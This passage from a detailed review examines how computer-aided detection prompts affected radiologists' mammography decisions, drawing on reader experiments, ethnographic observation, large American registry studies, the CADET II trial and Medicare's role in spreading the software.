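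The normal cases suggest another explanation, that readers had become less willing to recall in general, as the readers with CAD had in the 2004 experiment. On the normal cases that the AI wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer healthy women even though the prompts should have led them to recall more. The scores may have contributed, because the tool displayed any region scoring at least 10 out of 100, and a reader could easily take a mark labelled 10 or 35 as a sign that the area was probably harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal case with three such marks. Six of the ten readers flagged it for recall without AI, and only two did with AI.

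The order of the sessions may also have contributed, because every reader worked without AI first, whereas the HTA trial randomised the order. If readers had become less willing to recall women by the second session for reasons unrelated to the AI, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity risen anyway. The fall in sensitivity of 32 percentage points is probably too large for this to explain alone, but its size is very uncertain with 14 cancers and ten readers.

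### Less search or changed judgement?

Volunteers who expect CAD search less of the image, which is the natural explanation for the cancers they miss, since the cancers in their tasks are easy to recognise once seen. The case for changed judgement is stronger with radiologists. Gommers's readers covered less of the breast without any measurable loss of accuracy. Taib's readers became much less sensitive and also recalled fewer healthy women, though their gaze measures changed little.

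Marks do not always seem to shorten search, either. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists who saw marks from the start found lesions sooner but took longer overall and covered more of the lungs. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* describes a similar result in colon scans, where CAD drew readers to polyps faster but made them spend more time on the scan. Both tasks differ from mammography, and neither result shows what happens when the software marks nothing.

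Changed judgement probably harms experienced readers' performance more than reduced search does, though the evidence for this is indirect. A more direct test would compare how often readers, with and without AI, never looked at the cancers the AI missed, glanced at them, or looked at them for a long time and dismissed them. Reduced search would mostly increase the first group, and reassurance from the AI would mostly increase the last. The test would need many more than 14 such cancers and a random reading order.

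## Observations of readers at work

Gaze recordings show where readers looked but not how they reasoned about what they saw. Sociologists in the DIRC project therefore watched readers at work and asked them to explain each decision as they made it. The sociologists found that readers sometimes treated a prompt, or the lack of one, as evidence about whether a woman had cancer, although the software's makers meant prompts only to direct attention.

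### How the observers worked

In an ethnographic study described by Alberdi and colleagues in 2005, the DIRC observers spent about a month in total watching readers at work, partly in trial sessions and partly in everyday screening. They filmed the reading to review it in detail and asked readers to think aloud. Afterwards they discussed the cases that readers had found difficult, especially those that had taken a long time.

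The paper does not make clear how much CAD use the researchers saw outside the trial. Its abstract mentions use of the tool in everyday practice, but the main text describes everyday practice as the context in which a CAD tool "would be used", and the trial's readers were new to CAD. The findings about prompts probably come mainly from the trial.

Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2003) reported the trial observations separately in *‘Repairing’ the Machine*. They drew on ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make sense of their activities and account for them to others. Its researchers are interested in how someone reached and justified a decision more than in whether it was right.

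Some of the same researchers had already studied PROMAM, an experimental Scottish system. In *Prompting in practice*, Hartswood, Procter and Williams (1998) asked five radiologists at one screening centre to read 2,002 old cases, including 102 cancers. One radiologist read each case with prompts and another read it without. The researchers watched every session and held 16 interviews after sessions with prompts. PROMAM detected 94% of microcalcifications and 73% of masses, but it falsely prompted for microcalcifications in 54% of cases and for masses in 66%. Like the HTA readers, the radiologists therefore had many false prompts to deal with.

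### Explaining and predicting the prompts

The DIRC observers found that readers wanted to know what each prompt "meant". Sometimes a reader could see no reason for a prompt. At other times the reader decided that the software had marked a composite shadow, where overlapping tissue looks like a single mass, and that the shadow was harmless because the layers could be "picked apart". This explained both why the prompt was there and why the reader could dismiss it.

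Alberdi and colleagues compared the observations with the trial data and found that readers had dismissed some correct prompts as false, sometimes with convincing explanations.

Readers also formed a picture of what the tool would and would not mark, which the researchers called its "biography". They often remarked that they had expected a prompt on a feature they had already judged benign. The PROMAM radiologists began predicting prompts after as little as one session of about 100 cases, though one thought she was right only about half the time.

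Hartswood and colleagues approved of radiologists predicting prompts, because a radiologist who does so must already have examined the feature. They were more worried about radiologists who judged prompts from the printed sheet alone. The shape or position of a prompt often suggested that it marked a calcified blood vessel, the edge of the chest muscle or a flaw at the edge of the film. One radiologist said that the software was "crying wolf" so often at the edge of the film that she sometimes only glanced there. She added that it would be awful if there were a lesion there one day.

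Readers could also misunderstand how a tool worked. In earlier work on PROMAM, radiologists assumed that the system interpreted images much as they did. One was confused when it marked only one or two places in a breast full of benign calcifications, which a little knowledge of its clustering rules would have explained. An algorithm may also respond differently to two features that look the same to a radiologist. In the HTA trial, the software failed on only 15 cancers, so even a reader who recognised every failure would have had very few examples from which to learn what kinds of cancer it misses.

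After the trial, readers told the observers that CAD had drawn their attention to subtle signs and that its consistency made up for human lapses. They also complained that it marked artefacts, noise and obviously benign features, that the number of prompts was distracting, and that it missed obvious features.

If the software misses an obvious feature that the reader has already seen, this does no direct harm, but it may affect how the reader treats later prompts. A handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues cites experiments in which people trusted and relied on a computer aid much less once they noticed its errors. A reader who loses confidence for this reason may be judging the software on the cancers for which they least need its help. *Healthcare technologies and professional vision*, a companion paper on observing a CAD tool, recommends that evaluations consider how dependable users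 think the tool's evidence is.

### A recall in a dense breast

One reader was looking at a prompted area in what she called "quite difficult dense breasts", where normal tissue can hide a tumour. She said "it doesn't look like a mass" and "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that having seen the prompt she would probably recall the woman.

According to the makers' instructions, the reader should have based her decision only on what she saw in the prompted area, which did not resemble a mass. But she could not be sure that the dense tissue was hiding nothing, and she counted the prompt as a reason to recall the patient.

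Alberdi and colleagues attributed differences in how readers used prompts to the difficulty of the case, since a dense breast full of features poses problems that a clear one does not. A PROMAM radiologist similarly described needing confirmation in a dense breast, where "you go with the prompt". The two remarks concern different tools, so this is less likely to be one reader's habit.

Her reasoning may have been sound. Suppose the software marks 60% of cancers in tissue like this and 40% of the harmless areas that make a reader hesitate. A prompt then multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.5, so a reader who had put the chance at 1 in 20 should raise it to about 1 in 14. That could justify a recall if she was already close to recalling, but not if she had seen nothing to worry her. A prompt should count for less the more readily the software marks harmless dense tissue.

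The paper does not state whether the woman had cancer, so the recall may have caught a cancer with the help of CAD or been a commission error. Both interpretations depend on the reader's own account of what she would have done without the prompt. If this was a trial case, the reader would also have judged it without prompts, so the researchers could have checked her account, but they did not report a comparison.

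### Checking what readers said

Hartswood and colleagues compared radiologists' accounts with their decisions. In 11 of the 16 interviews, radiologists said that prompts had affected at least one decision about recall. Some had noticed a feature they would otherwise have overlooked, which is how the designers intended prompts to help. Others had been undecided until they saw a prompt, and some found the absence of a prompt "reassuring". They had been trained to judge a feature only from the film, but the researchers concluded that this instruction was not enough.

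The researchers then looked at the cases that only one of the two radiologists had recalled. They counted how often PROMAM had marked the feature that worried the radiologist, whether or not the radiologist had seen the prompt.

| Who recalled the case | Feature marked | Feature not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist with prompts | 35 | 34 | 69 |
| Only the radiologist without prompts | 31 | 65 | 96 |

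PROMAM had marked the feature in 51% of the recalls that radiologists made only with prompts, compared with 32% of those they made only without prompts (p = 0.017). Hartswood and colleagues inferred that prompts had influenced decisions, either by revealing features that radiologists had overlooked or by changing how they judged ones they had already seen.

The counts suggest that missing prompts mattered more than the interviews implied. Recalls for marked features were about as common with prompts as without (35 and 31), but recalls for unmarked features were about half as common with prompts (34 and 65). One radiologist's remarks suggested to the researchers that a missing prompt merely confirmed a decision she had already made. If that were generally true, missing prompts would not have reduced the number of recalls.

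The pattern has other possible explanations. Different radiologists read each case with and without prompts, and some did more of one kind of reading than the other. The radiologists with prompts recorded themselves whether a prompt was correct, while a member of the PROMAM team and another radiologist later assessed the recalls made without prompts. If the radiologists with prompts too readily judged them correct, some of the 35 recalls belong with the 34, and the pattern would be weaker. The table also does not show which of the women had cancer.

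The HTA observations and statistics also agreed. Observers saw readers use the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall, and the reanalysis found fewer false recalls on normal cases without prompts. The observers' findings also helped the DIRC engineers avoid unrealistic assumptions in their reliability model. But both kinds of evidence came from the same trial and the same research project, so their agreement is less convincing than it would be if separate teams had studied separate readers. The PROMAM results add some support because they concern another tool.

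Observation cannot show how many decisions prompts changed or whether the changes helped women with cancer. Thinking aloud may make readers more careful, and people do not always know why they made a decision. The later discussions also concentrated on cases readers had found difficult, so they provide little evidence about routine ones.

Interviews are especially poor at detecting whether readers search less thoroughly, since readers cannot describe a cancer they never noticed. Alberdi and colleagues reported finding no evidence that missing prompts made readers pay less attention, but this is weak evidence against the idea because their methods were much better suited to detecting reassurance.

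It can be hard to tell from outcomes alone why readers ignore correct prompts. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* describes how Fiona Gilbert and colleagues tried to explain such decisions in CADET II, a British trial of CAD. Readers using CAD had recalled 160 of 201 cancers and ignored 16 that the software had correctly marked. Two experienced radiologists reviewed the images and recorded breast density, the number of marks, and the size, type and subtlety of the cancers, but found no obvious pattern. Recordings of the readers thinking aloud might have shown whether they had found reasons to dismiss these prompts.

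### What the trial left out

In everyday work, readers can consult earlier mammograms and medical records, which the trial left out. An area that has looked the same for years is usually less worrying than a new one, so an earlier mammogram might have settled some of the doubts that trial readers used prompts to resolve. Alberdi and colleagues warned that such information could change how readers interpret CAD output. The trial also left out second readers and group discussions.

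Screening centres organised double reading in very different ways. For *Computer-Aided Mammography* (Hartswood and Procter, 1999), researchers visited two Scottish and four English screening centres, spending two months at one and a week at each of the others. Readers worked through 50 to 150 cases at a sitting, often in a quiet moment or at the end of the day. One centre had recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, but changed to arbitration by a third reader when there were too many recalls to manage. Another centre stopped discussing disagreements because readers would not give up their own decisions. A third centre double-read only about half its cases, partly because two of its readers had got used to working alone during a staff shortage.

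Only one of the six centres hid the first reader's opinion from the second. Many readers were therefore used to seeing someone else's advice when they judged a case. A PROMAM radiologist compared a prompt to a colleague asking her to look at a case, which made her more suspicious before she had seen anything herself. The important difference is that she could ask a colleague to explain the request, but could not ask the system to explain a prompt.

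Double reading could reduce the harm from CAD if the second reader recalled a woman whom the first had dismissed because the software gave no prompt. It would be less protective if both readers used the same software, since the same missing prompt could reassure them both. The HTA trial could not show which effect would be larger. The researchers had also chosen the six centres for their suitability for trials of PROMAM, so the centres were not a representative sample.

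*Performance management in breast screening* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2002) reports that readers also helped one another to maintain their standards. Hartswood and Procter worried that a prompting system could change working practices in ways that weakened existing safeguards against error. A programme that replaced one of its readers with software, for example, would lose that reader's conversations with colleagues as well as the second opinion.

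In *'Repairing' the Machine*, Hartswood and colleagues argued that conventional clinical trials fail to grasp the "situated, social and collaborative dimensions of medical work". This is a good reason not to assume that a trial's average result will hold in every clinic. Trials are still needed, because a month of observation could not have shown that average sensitivity had stayed the same. Alberdi and colleagues held the more moderate view that a behaviour seen in a trial is likely to occur in practice too, but that the trial cannot establish how often it does so there.

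### What radiologists say about CAD and AI

American radiologists had much more experience of CAD than the HTA readers. *Radiologists' Perceptions of Computer Aided Detection Versus Double Reading for Mammography Interpretation* reports a postal survey of 257 radiologists in community practice. Of these, 64% used CAD for more than half of their screening cases, while fewer than 5% used double reading that often. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement.

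| Statement | CAD | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the cancer detection rate | 55% | 74% |
| Increases the recall rate | 65% | 50% |
| Reassures mammographers | 65% | 81% |
| Reassures patients | 74% | 73% |
| Takes too much time | 16% | 71% |
| Improves the profitability of breast imaging | 44% | 2% |
| Protects radiologists from malpractice suits | 12% | 36% |

(The survey's abstract describes the second row as agreement that recall rates decrease, but the full results have "increases".)

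The radiologists thought more highly of a second human reader than of the computer, but they mostly used the computer. Time and money are an obvious explanation, although the survey had no question about why individuals chose one or the other. Only 28% double read any screening cases, so most opinions about double reading came from people with little current experience of it.

Radiologists who used CAD liked it better than non-users did. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by their overall attitude to CAD, and estimated that 60% of users belonged to the most favourable group, compared with 12% of non-users. Users may have adopted CAD because they already thought well of it, or come to think well of it through use. Radiologists with fellowship training in breast imaging were less enthusiastic, with 18% in the most favourable group compared with 38% of the others, but only 21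 respondents had this training.

The survey answers are a poor guide to how CAD affects decisions, because radiologists seldom learn of cancers they dismissed because a prompt was missing. The finding that CAD "reassures mammographers" is also ambiguous. It could mean that radiologists feel more comfortable with decisions they would have made anyway, or that they recall fewer women when the software marks nothing. None of the survey's statements distinguished between the two, whereas the PROMAM interviews and recall counts at least allowed researchers to compare radiologists' reassurance with their decisions.

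Field research has found that radiologists may also disregard the output of newer AI tools. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess bone age. In all three, the AI's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgement without explanation, which left the radiologist less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the results in their final decisions, and they routinely worked out how the AI's conclusion related to their own. The HTA readers had tried to do much the same with prompts, which gave them more information than a score for a whole case would, because each prompt pointed to a feature they could examine.

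## CAD in routine screening

The laboratory experiments used case sets in which cancer was common, and no woman's care depended on the readings. Meanwhile, clinics were using CAD on real patients, and their results varied. Alberdi and colleagues listed three clinical studies that reported more cancers detected with CAD, others in which CAD made little difference or did worse than a second reader, and one in which specificity fell.

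Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Researchers have compared radiologists using CAD with the same radiologists moments earlier, with the same clinic in earlier years, with other clinics, and with pairs of readers.

### The same reader before and after the prompts

In 2001 Freer and Ulissey published a study of 12,860 women at an American community breast centre. The radiologist recorded a decision without CAD, then immediately looked at the prompts and recorded a second decision. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) call this method sequential reading in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

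*CADEAT*, a position paper by two Italian screening and radiology groups (Chersevani, Ciatto and colleagues), gives the counts from Freer and Ulissey's study. Before seeing the prompts, the radiologists recalled 830 women and found 41 cancers. The prompts led to another 156 recalls and 8 more cancers. This raised the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7% and detection from 3.2 to 3.8 cancers per 1,000 women. About one in 20 of the extra recalls led to a cancer, the same proportion as for the original recalls, so at face value the prompts were well worth having.

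Three later studies, by groups under Birdwell, Ko and Morton, used the same design and found smaller gains.

| Sequential study | Cancers found before prompts | Added after prompts | Increase in cancers | Increase in recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey, 2001 | 41 | 8 | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Birdwell, 2005 | 27 | 2 | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Ko, 2006 | 45 | 2 | 4.4% | 16.6% |
| Morton, 2006 | 105 | 8 | 7.6% | 9.6% |
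| All four | 218 | 20 | 9.2% | 12.1% |

Freer and Ulissey's result rests on only eight extra cancers, so even if chance were the only source of error, the true gain could be anywhere from about 8% to 38%. In the other three studies combined, CAD found 12 cancers in addition to the 177 found without it, a gain of 7%.

The design has a more serious problem, which a larger study would not solve. The first decision is meant to show what the radiologist would have done without CAD, but the radiologist knows that prompts are coming. In the experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, untrained volunteers covered less of an image when they expected prompts. A radiologist might do the same, or might put off a doubtful recall until the software has marked the case. Either habit makes the first decision worse than a normal unaided reading, so the study credits the prompts with cancers that the radiologist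 would have found alone.

Suppose a group of women has 100 cancers, and a radiologist who reads without CAD and expects no prompts would find 80 of them. When expecting prompts, the same radiologist finds 76 before seeing them and 6 more afterward, for a total of 82. A study comparing the counts before and after the prompts would report a gain of 6 on 76, or 8%, when the real gain was 2 on 80, or 2.5%. If the radiologist found only 3 more cancers after seeing the prompts, the total would be 79, one fewer than without CAD, but the study would still report a gain of 4%.

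A sequential study could hardly show a loss, because CAD makers instruct radiologists not to cancel a recall when a prompt is missing. Some of the gain may also come from looking twice. To measure that, researchers would have to have radiologists look again at some cases without prompts.

Radiologists who must commit to a decision just before a computer checks it may instead search harder than usual, which would make CAD look less useful than it is. Freer and Ulissey's figures don't show which effect was larger. Before seeing the CAD prompts, their radiologists found 3.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.1 for Lehman's radiologists working without CAD. A careless first look could explain the lower rate, but the women at their centre may also have had fewer cancers.

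### Before and after a clinic adopts CAD

Comparing a clinic's results before and after it buys CAD avoids this problem, because radiologists in the earlier period had no prompts to wait for. Gur and colleagues (2004) made this comparison and found almost no change in cancer detection. Chersevani and colleagues give the increase as 4 cancers on top of 206, or 1.9%. Those 4 are the difference between two periods with different patients, whereas a sequential study counts individual women whose cancers were revealed by a prompt.

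This difference is very imprecise. If the two periods were of similar size, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of up to 40 cancers in either direction, and an increase of 40 would have been about as large as the one Freer and Ulissey found. Gur's result is therefore weaker evidence against CAD than it first appears. Cupples and colleagues (2005) used the same design in a regional screening programme and found 17 more cancers on a base of 101, with 7.8% more recalls. That gain could also be due to chance.

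Clinics also change in other ways over the years, as a later Spanish study illustrates. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD with single reader works for breast screening, Spanish say* (2014), Xavier Bargalló's group in Barcelona compared 21,321 screening mammograms that one radiologist had read with CAD against 47,462 earlier ones that two readers had judged. Detection rose from 5.25 to 6.1 cancers per 1,000, or by 16%, while recalls fell slightly, from 7.24% to 7.02%. (The article prints the detection rates as percentages, but its other figures show that they must be per 1,000.)

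Bargalló's group thought the improvement in these totals came mainly from the readers, not the software. The hospital had chosen these readers for the new arrangement on their past performance. The Barcelona radiologists had also recorded whether the prompts changed their minds. They recalled 25 women because of a prompt, and none had cancer. Bargalló did allow that CAD might influence readers in subtler ways than they reported.

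### Comparing clinics and radiologists

The largest studies used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded American network that links mammograms to cancer registries. The registries include cancers diagnosed after a negative screen, so researchers could measure sensitivity as well as count the cancers that screening found.

Joshua Fenton, of the University of California, Davis, led the first of these studies. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (2007) reports that it used the records of more than 222,000 women screened at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, of whom 2,351 developed cancer within a year. Seven of the facilities, with 38 radiologists, adopted the ImageChecker during those years. The recall rate there rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies rose by a fifth, but the number of cancers found per 1,000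 mammograms barely changed.

In 2015 Lehman's group used newer records, from 2003 to 2009, when clinics had moved to digital mammography. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD with 129,807 read without it. The mammograms came from 323,973 women and were read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. In the table, Fenton's figures compare the seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD, and Lehman's are estimates from a statistical model.

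| | Fenton 2007, before CAD | Fenton 2007, after CAD | Lehman 2015, without CAD | Lehman 2015, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Invasive cancers per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 | 3.05 | 2.91 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

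Of Fenton's measures in the table, only specificity clearly changed. The share of recalled women who had cancer also fell, from 4.1% to 3.2%. Across all 43 facilities, overall accuracy was significantly lower with CAD than without it (area under the curve 0.87 versus 0.92). The rise in sensitivity could easily be chance (p = 0.32), because only 156 women at the seven facilities had cancer after CAD arrived. Fenton's group estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure an effect on sensitivity properly.

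This uncertainty also affects a widely reported estimate from the National Cancer Institute (2007) that, for every additional cancer diagnosed because of CAD, 156 women were falsely recalled and 14 had unnecessary biopsies. The estimate assumes that the rise in sensitivity was real. In the observed counts, CAD was associated with about 31 more recalls and 0.05 more cancers detected per 1,000 women, or roughly 600 additional recalls per additional cancer. The increase in recalls is well established, but these data are not enough to determine how many additional cancers were found because of CAD.

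Fenton's group repeated the work on a much larger scale in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011). The study covered 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million film mammograms, taken at 90 facilities between 1998 and 2006, according to MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*. Yee (2011) reported in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that specificity was again significantly lower with CAD, and that sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without it. Invasive cancers were also no smaller or less advanced with CAD, according to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. The two studies' results are not fully independent, because both drew on the same network and their years overlapped.

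Lehman's group found no benefit from CAD on any overall measure of accuracy. Radiologists recalled 10.3% of women with CAD and 9.0% without it, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and between radiologists. The 95% confidence interval for cancers found ran from about 16% fewer with CAD to 15% more. This excludes a gain as large as Freer and Ulissey's, but not the 7% gain from the other sequential studies. The result for sensitivity is less favourable to CAD. If radiologists found 87.3% of cancers without CAD, the confidence interval for sensitivity implies that they found between about 80% and 88% with it.

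Diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, did become more common with CAD. The rate was higher in both studies in the table, significantly so in Lehman's. DCIS often shows up as microcalcifications, which the software marks well. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton, Xing and colleagues, 2013) examined the records of 163,099 women aged 67 to 89, and Lehman and colleagues described its DCIS results as consistent with their own.

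Detecting more DCIS may or may not benefit women, because treating it can prevent an invasive cancer but some of it would never have caused harm. The ASCO Post quoted the 2013 study's warning that many of these lesions "may be overdiagnosed, particularly in an older population". If the extra DCIS was dangerous, finding it early should eventually reduce invasive cancers, but these studies did not follow women long enough to show that.

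### Inexperience and differences between clinics

The seven facilities in Fenton's first study had used CAD for an average of only 18 months, so their radiologists may still have been learning to use it. However, when the researchers left out the first three months at each facility, the fall in specificity was no smaller, and they found no sign that CAD's effect changed over time. Lehman's group left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and reported that this made no difference, though they did not publish the figures.

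The objection may be partly right about false recalls, which rose sharply in the first study but show no clear increase in Lehman's later data. Radiologists' experience, newer software or the change from film to digital images could explain the difference. But even if radiologists learned to dismiss false prompts, they did not find more cancers with CAD.

The other objection is that clinics with CAD differ from clinics without it. Fenton's before-and-after figures partly avoid this problem by comparing seven facilities with themselves. In *Computer-Aided Detection May Not Improve Breast Cancer Screening* (2015), Emily Conant, then chief of breast imaging at the University of Pennsylvania Medical Center, made a similar complaint about Lehman's study. She pointed out that radiologists vary greatly in skill and thought the researchers had been unable to account for these differences.

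Of the 271 radiologists Lehman's group studied, 82 never used CAD, 82 always did, and 107 used it for some mammograms but not others. The group compared the 107 radiologists' own readings with and without CAD, which removes lasting differences in skill between radiologists. Their sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it, and the odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Their specificity was about the same either way. Lehman suggested that radiologists may be "overly dependent on the technology" and ignore suspicious lesions that it doesn't mark.

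This is the most worrying clinical result for CAD, but its size is open to doubt. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in these as in the whole study, they included about 230 cancers, and the gap of 6.3 percentage points amounts to about 15 of them. The confidence interval almost reaches 1, the value for no effect, and the researchers advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

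Comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD also leaves differences between the women they screened. Many of these radiologists worked at some sites with CAD and others without it, and the sites may have served different patients. Across the whole study, 73% of mammograms read with CAD came from women screened a year earlier, compared with 58% of those read without it. This matters because sensitivity varies with the time since the last screening. In Fenton's 2007 data, it was 77% for women last screened 9 to 15 months before and 88% for those last screened 21 to 27 months before, perhaps because cancers have less time to grow over the shorter interval. Lehman's group adjusted for this interval, age and ethnicity. But breast density, which affects how easily a reader can see a cancer, was missing from 40% of the records without CAD, so they could not adjust for it as thoroughly.

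The loss is also too large to explain easily by readers' reliance on the absence of prompts. If the software failed to mark a quarter of cancers, readers' sensitivity for those cancers would have to fall by 25 points to lower overall sensitivity by 6.3 points. If it failed to mark only a tenth, their sensitivity would have to fall by 63 points. Sensitivity for unmarked cancers fell by 7 points in Taplin's experiment and by 21 in the less reliable British experiment of 2004. A real loss of one or two points in overall sensitivity would fit these experiments better. The American studies are therefore good evidence against a large benefit but only weak evidence of harm.

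### One reader with CAD or two readers

The HTA trial had tested whether prompts improve a single reader's decisions. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), by Fiona Gilbert and colleagues, reports the results of CADET II, an English trial that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women attending routine screening. Their main comparison used matched pairs, in which the same woman's mammograms were judged both by two readers and by one reader with CAD.

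CADET II was an equivalence trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule it out. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one.

Double reading found 199 cancers and single reading with CAD found 198. Single reading with CAD led to 1,100 recalls and double reading to 947, a difference of about 5 for every 1,000 women screened. Chersevani and colleagues thought this was probably the most robust study of the question. They also tabulated comparisons by Khoo, Georgian-Smith and Gromet, in which CAD did slightly worse at detecting cancers.

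| Study | Cancers, two readers | Cancers, one reader with CAD | Recalls, two readers | Recalls, one reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoo, 2005 | 61 | 57 | 352 | 373 |
| Georgian-Smith, 2007 | 15 | 13 | 459 | 406 |
| Gromet, 2008 | 530 | 499 | 14,138 | 12,594 |
| CADET II, 2008 | 199 | 198 | 947 | 1,100 |

Gromet's study supplies most of the cases, but Lehman's group classed it as using historical controls, so it shares the weaknesses of other before-and-after studies. The other three studies combined show 3% fewer cancers and 7% more recalls with CAD.

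The two methods in CADET II may also have found cancers in different women, even though their totals were nearly identical. If each method had found about 30 cancers that the other missed, for example, chance could have shifted the difference between the totals by about 15 either way. A true deficit of a few per cent, such as Khoo's figures suggest, would then remain possible.

CADET II does not contradict the American studies, because it did not include a single reader working without CAD. Fenton and Lehman compared one reader with CAD to one reader without it, whereas in CADET II one reader with CAD matched two readers. This could have happened because CAD helped the single reader or because the second reader added little, and we cannot tell which from the trial.

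These results still conflict somewhat. In studies that Chersevani and colleagues pooled, a second reader found 9% more cancers. If the same was true in CADET II, a single reader would have found about 182 cancers without CAD, and CAD would have added about 16. That would be a larger benefit than the American data suggest, though within Lehman's confidence interval for cancers found.

Recall rates may help explain why the American studies and CADET II had different results. Radiologists in the American studies recalled about one woman in ten, while pairs of readers in CADET II recalled about one in thirty. A reader who recalls few women leaves more doubtful cases in which a prompt could change the decision. The single readers in CADET II also recalled 16% more women than the pairs, so some of their success may have come from a greater willingness to recall.

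Chersevani and colleagues explained that a second reader brings different criteria as well as another look at the mammogram, whereas a CAD prompt leaves the decision to the original reader. A reader who regards small, regular shadows as benign will go on dismissing them when CAD marks them, but a colleague who worries about such shadows may recall the woman. In the pooled studies, this difference appeared mostly in recalls, which rose by 29% with a second reader and by 12.5% with CAD, while the increases in cancers detected were similar.

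### What the studies show when pooled

In 2008 Taylor and Potts published two systematic reviews, one of CAD and one of second readers. According to Lehman and colleagues, the ten studies in the CAD review together showed a significant increase in recalls with CAD but no significant improvement in cancer detection.

The Italian groups reached a more favourable conclusion and recommended CAD for radiologists who read alone. The extra cancers in their own list of studies added up to an increase of 10.6%. But 85 of the 129 extra cancers came from four retrospective studies in Florence, and much of the rest came from sequential studies that may overstate the benefit. Without the Florence studies, the increase is 7.4%.

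Their table also understates the increase in recalls in Fenton's 2007 study. It lists 3.0%, but its figures for other studies are proportional increases. The recall rate in Fenton's study rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, which is about 3 percentage points but a proportional increase of nearly a third. The error does not affect their totals, because they had no counts from Fenton to include.

Radiologists have been advised not to assume that they will get the average benefit from CAD, and to check how many extra cancers they detect and how many extra women they recall when using it. The gain in cancers is hard for one reader to measure because the numbers are so small. A radiologist who reads 5,000 cases a year might see 30 cancers, so a 7% gain would mean about two more, which is far too few to distinguish from chance.

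### How payment spread CAD

The United States adopted CAD before these results were available. In 2001, three years after FDA approval, radiologists there read fewer than 5% of screening mammograms with CAD. That year Congress extended Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65, to cover it. The programme's administrators increased the payment in 2002, and use grew quickly.

Fenton, Zhu and colleagues (2012), in *External Validation of Medicare Claims Codes for Digital Mammography and Computer-Aided Detection*, compared Medicare claims with clinical records in four states. In their sample, radiologists used CAD on 28% of mammograms in 2003, 44% in 2004, 51% in 2005 and 57% in 2006. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. CAD was therefore already the usual practice for older women when Fenton's first large study appeared in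 2007. Fenton then called it "unfortunate that the use of the software has proliferated so widely" before anyone was certain of its benefits.

Clinics received a supplement for each examination with CAD, whether or not the prompts helped. Most of the cost was in buying the system, so each use after that brought in money. At the 1998 list price of $179,500, a fee of $20 would cover the purchase after about 9,000 examinations, and a fee of $7 after about 26,000. These fees are from 2015, so the calculation is only a rough guide to what early buyers expected.

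CAD also spread for reasons other than payment. Digital mammography removed the need to scan films, a step that had made CAD slow and awkward, and American radiologists usually had no second reader. Payment rules also affected how the two technologies spread together, because Medicare did not pay the supplements for both digital mammography and CAD on the same mammogram until 2004. In the network that Lehman's group studied, digital mammograms read with CAD rose from 5% of all screening mammograms in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

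CAD had limited success in Europe, which Chersevani and colleagues attributed to the trouble and expense of the film version and to the lack of reimbursement from national health systems. European programmes also had less need of CAD because they used double reading, so comparing the two continents cannot isolate the effect of payment. The contrast does suggest that the clinical evidence, which was available on both continents, did not determine how widely CAD was adopted.

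Rapid adoption also made better evidence harder to gather. By the time Lehman's group could study experienced users, few radiologists still worked without CAD. The 107 who read both with and without it used it for a median of 93% of their mammograms, which is partly why the comparison within this group is so imprecise.

In 2015 Medicare still paid about $7 for each use of CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total at over $400 million a year, which implies an average of about $15 for each of the roughly 26 million screening mammograms that radiologists read with CAD. They saw no case for continuing to pay extra for CAD. Fenton (2015), *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary published with their study, called on Congress to withdraw coverage.

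Fenton also argued that society should not invest broadly in a new medical technology until large studies have shown that it works in practice. But a study of 750,000 mammograms is possible only after many clinics have adopted the technology. CADET II produced a useful comparison with 31,057 women, because judging the same mammograms in two ways removes the differences between patients that make observational studies uncertain. Before Medicare began to pay for CAD, researchers could have run a paired trial of similar size that compared one reader using CAD with one reader who expected no prompts.

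## Reader experiments with deep-learning AI

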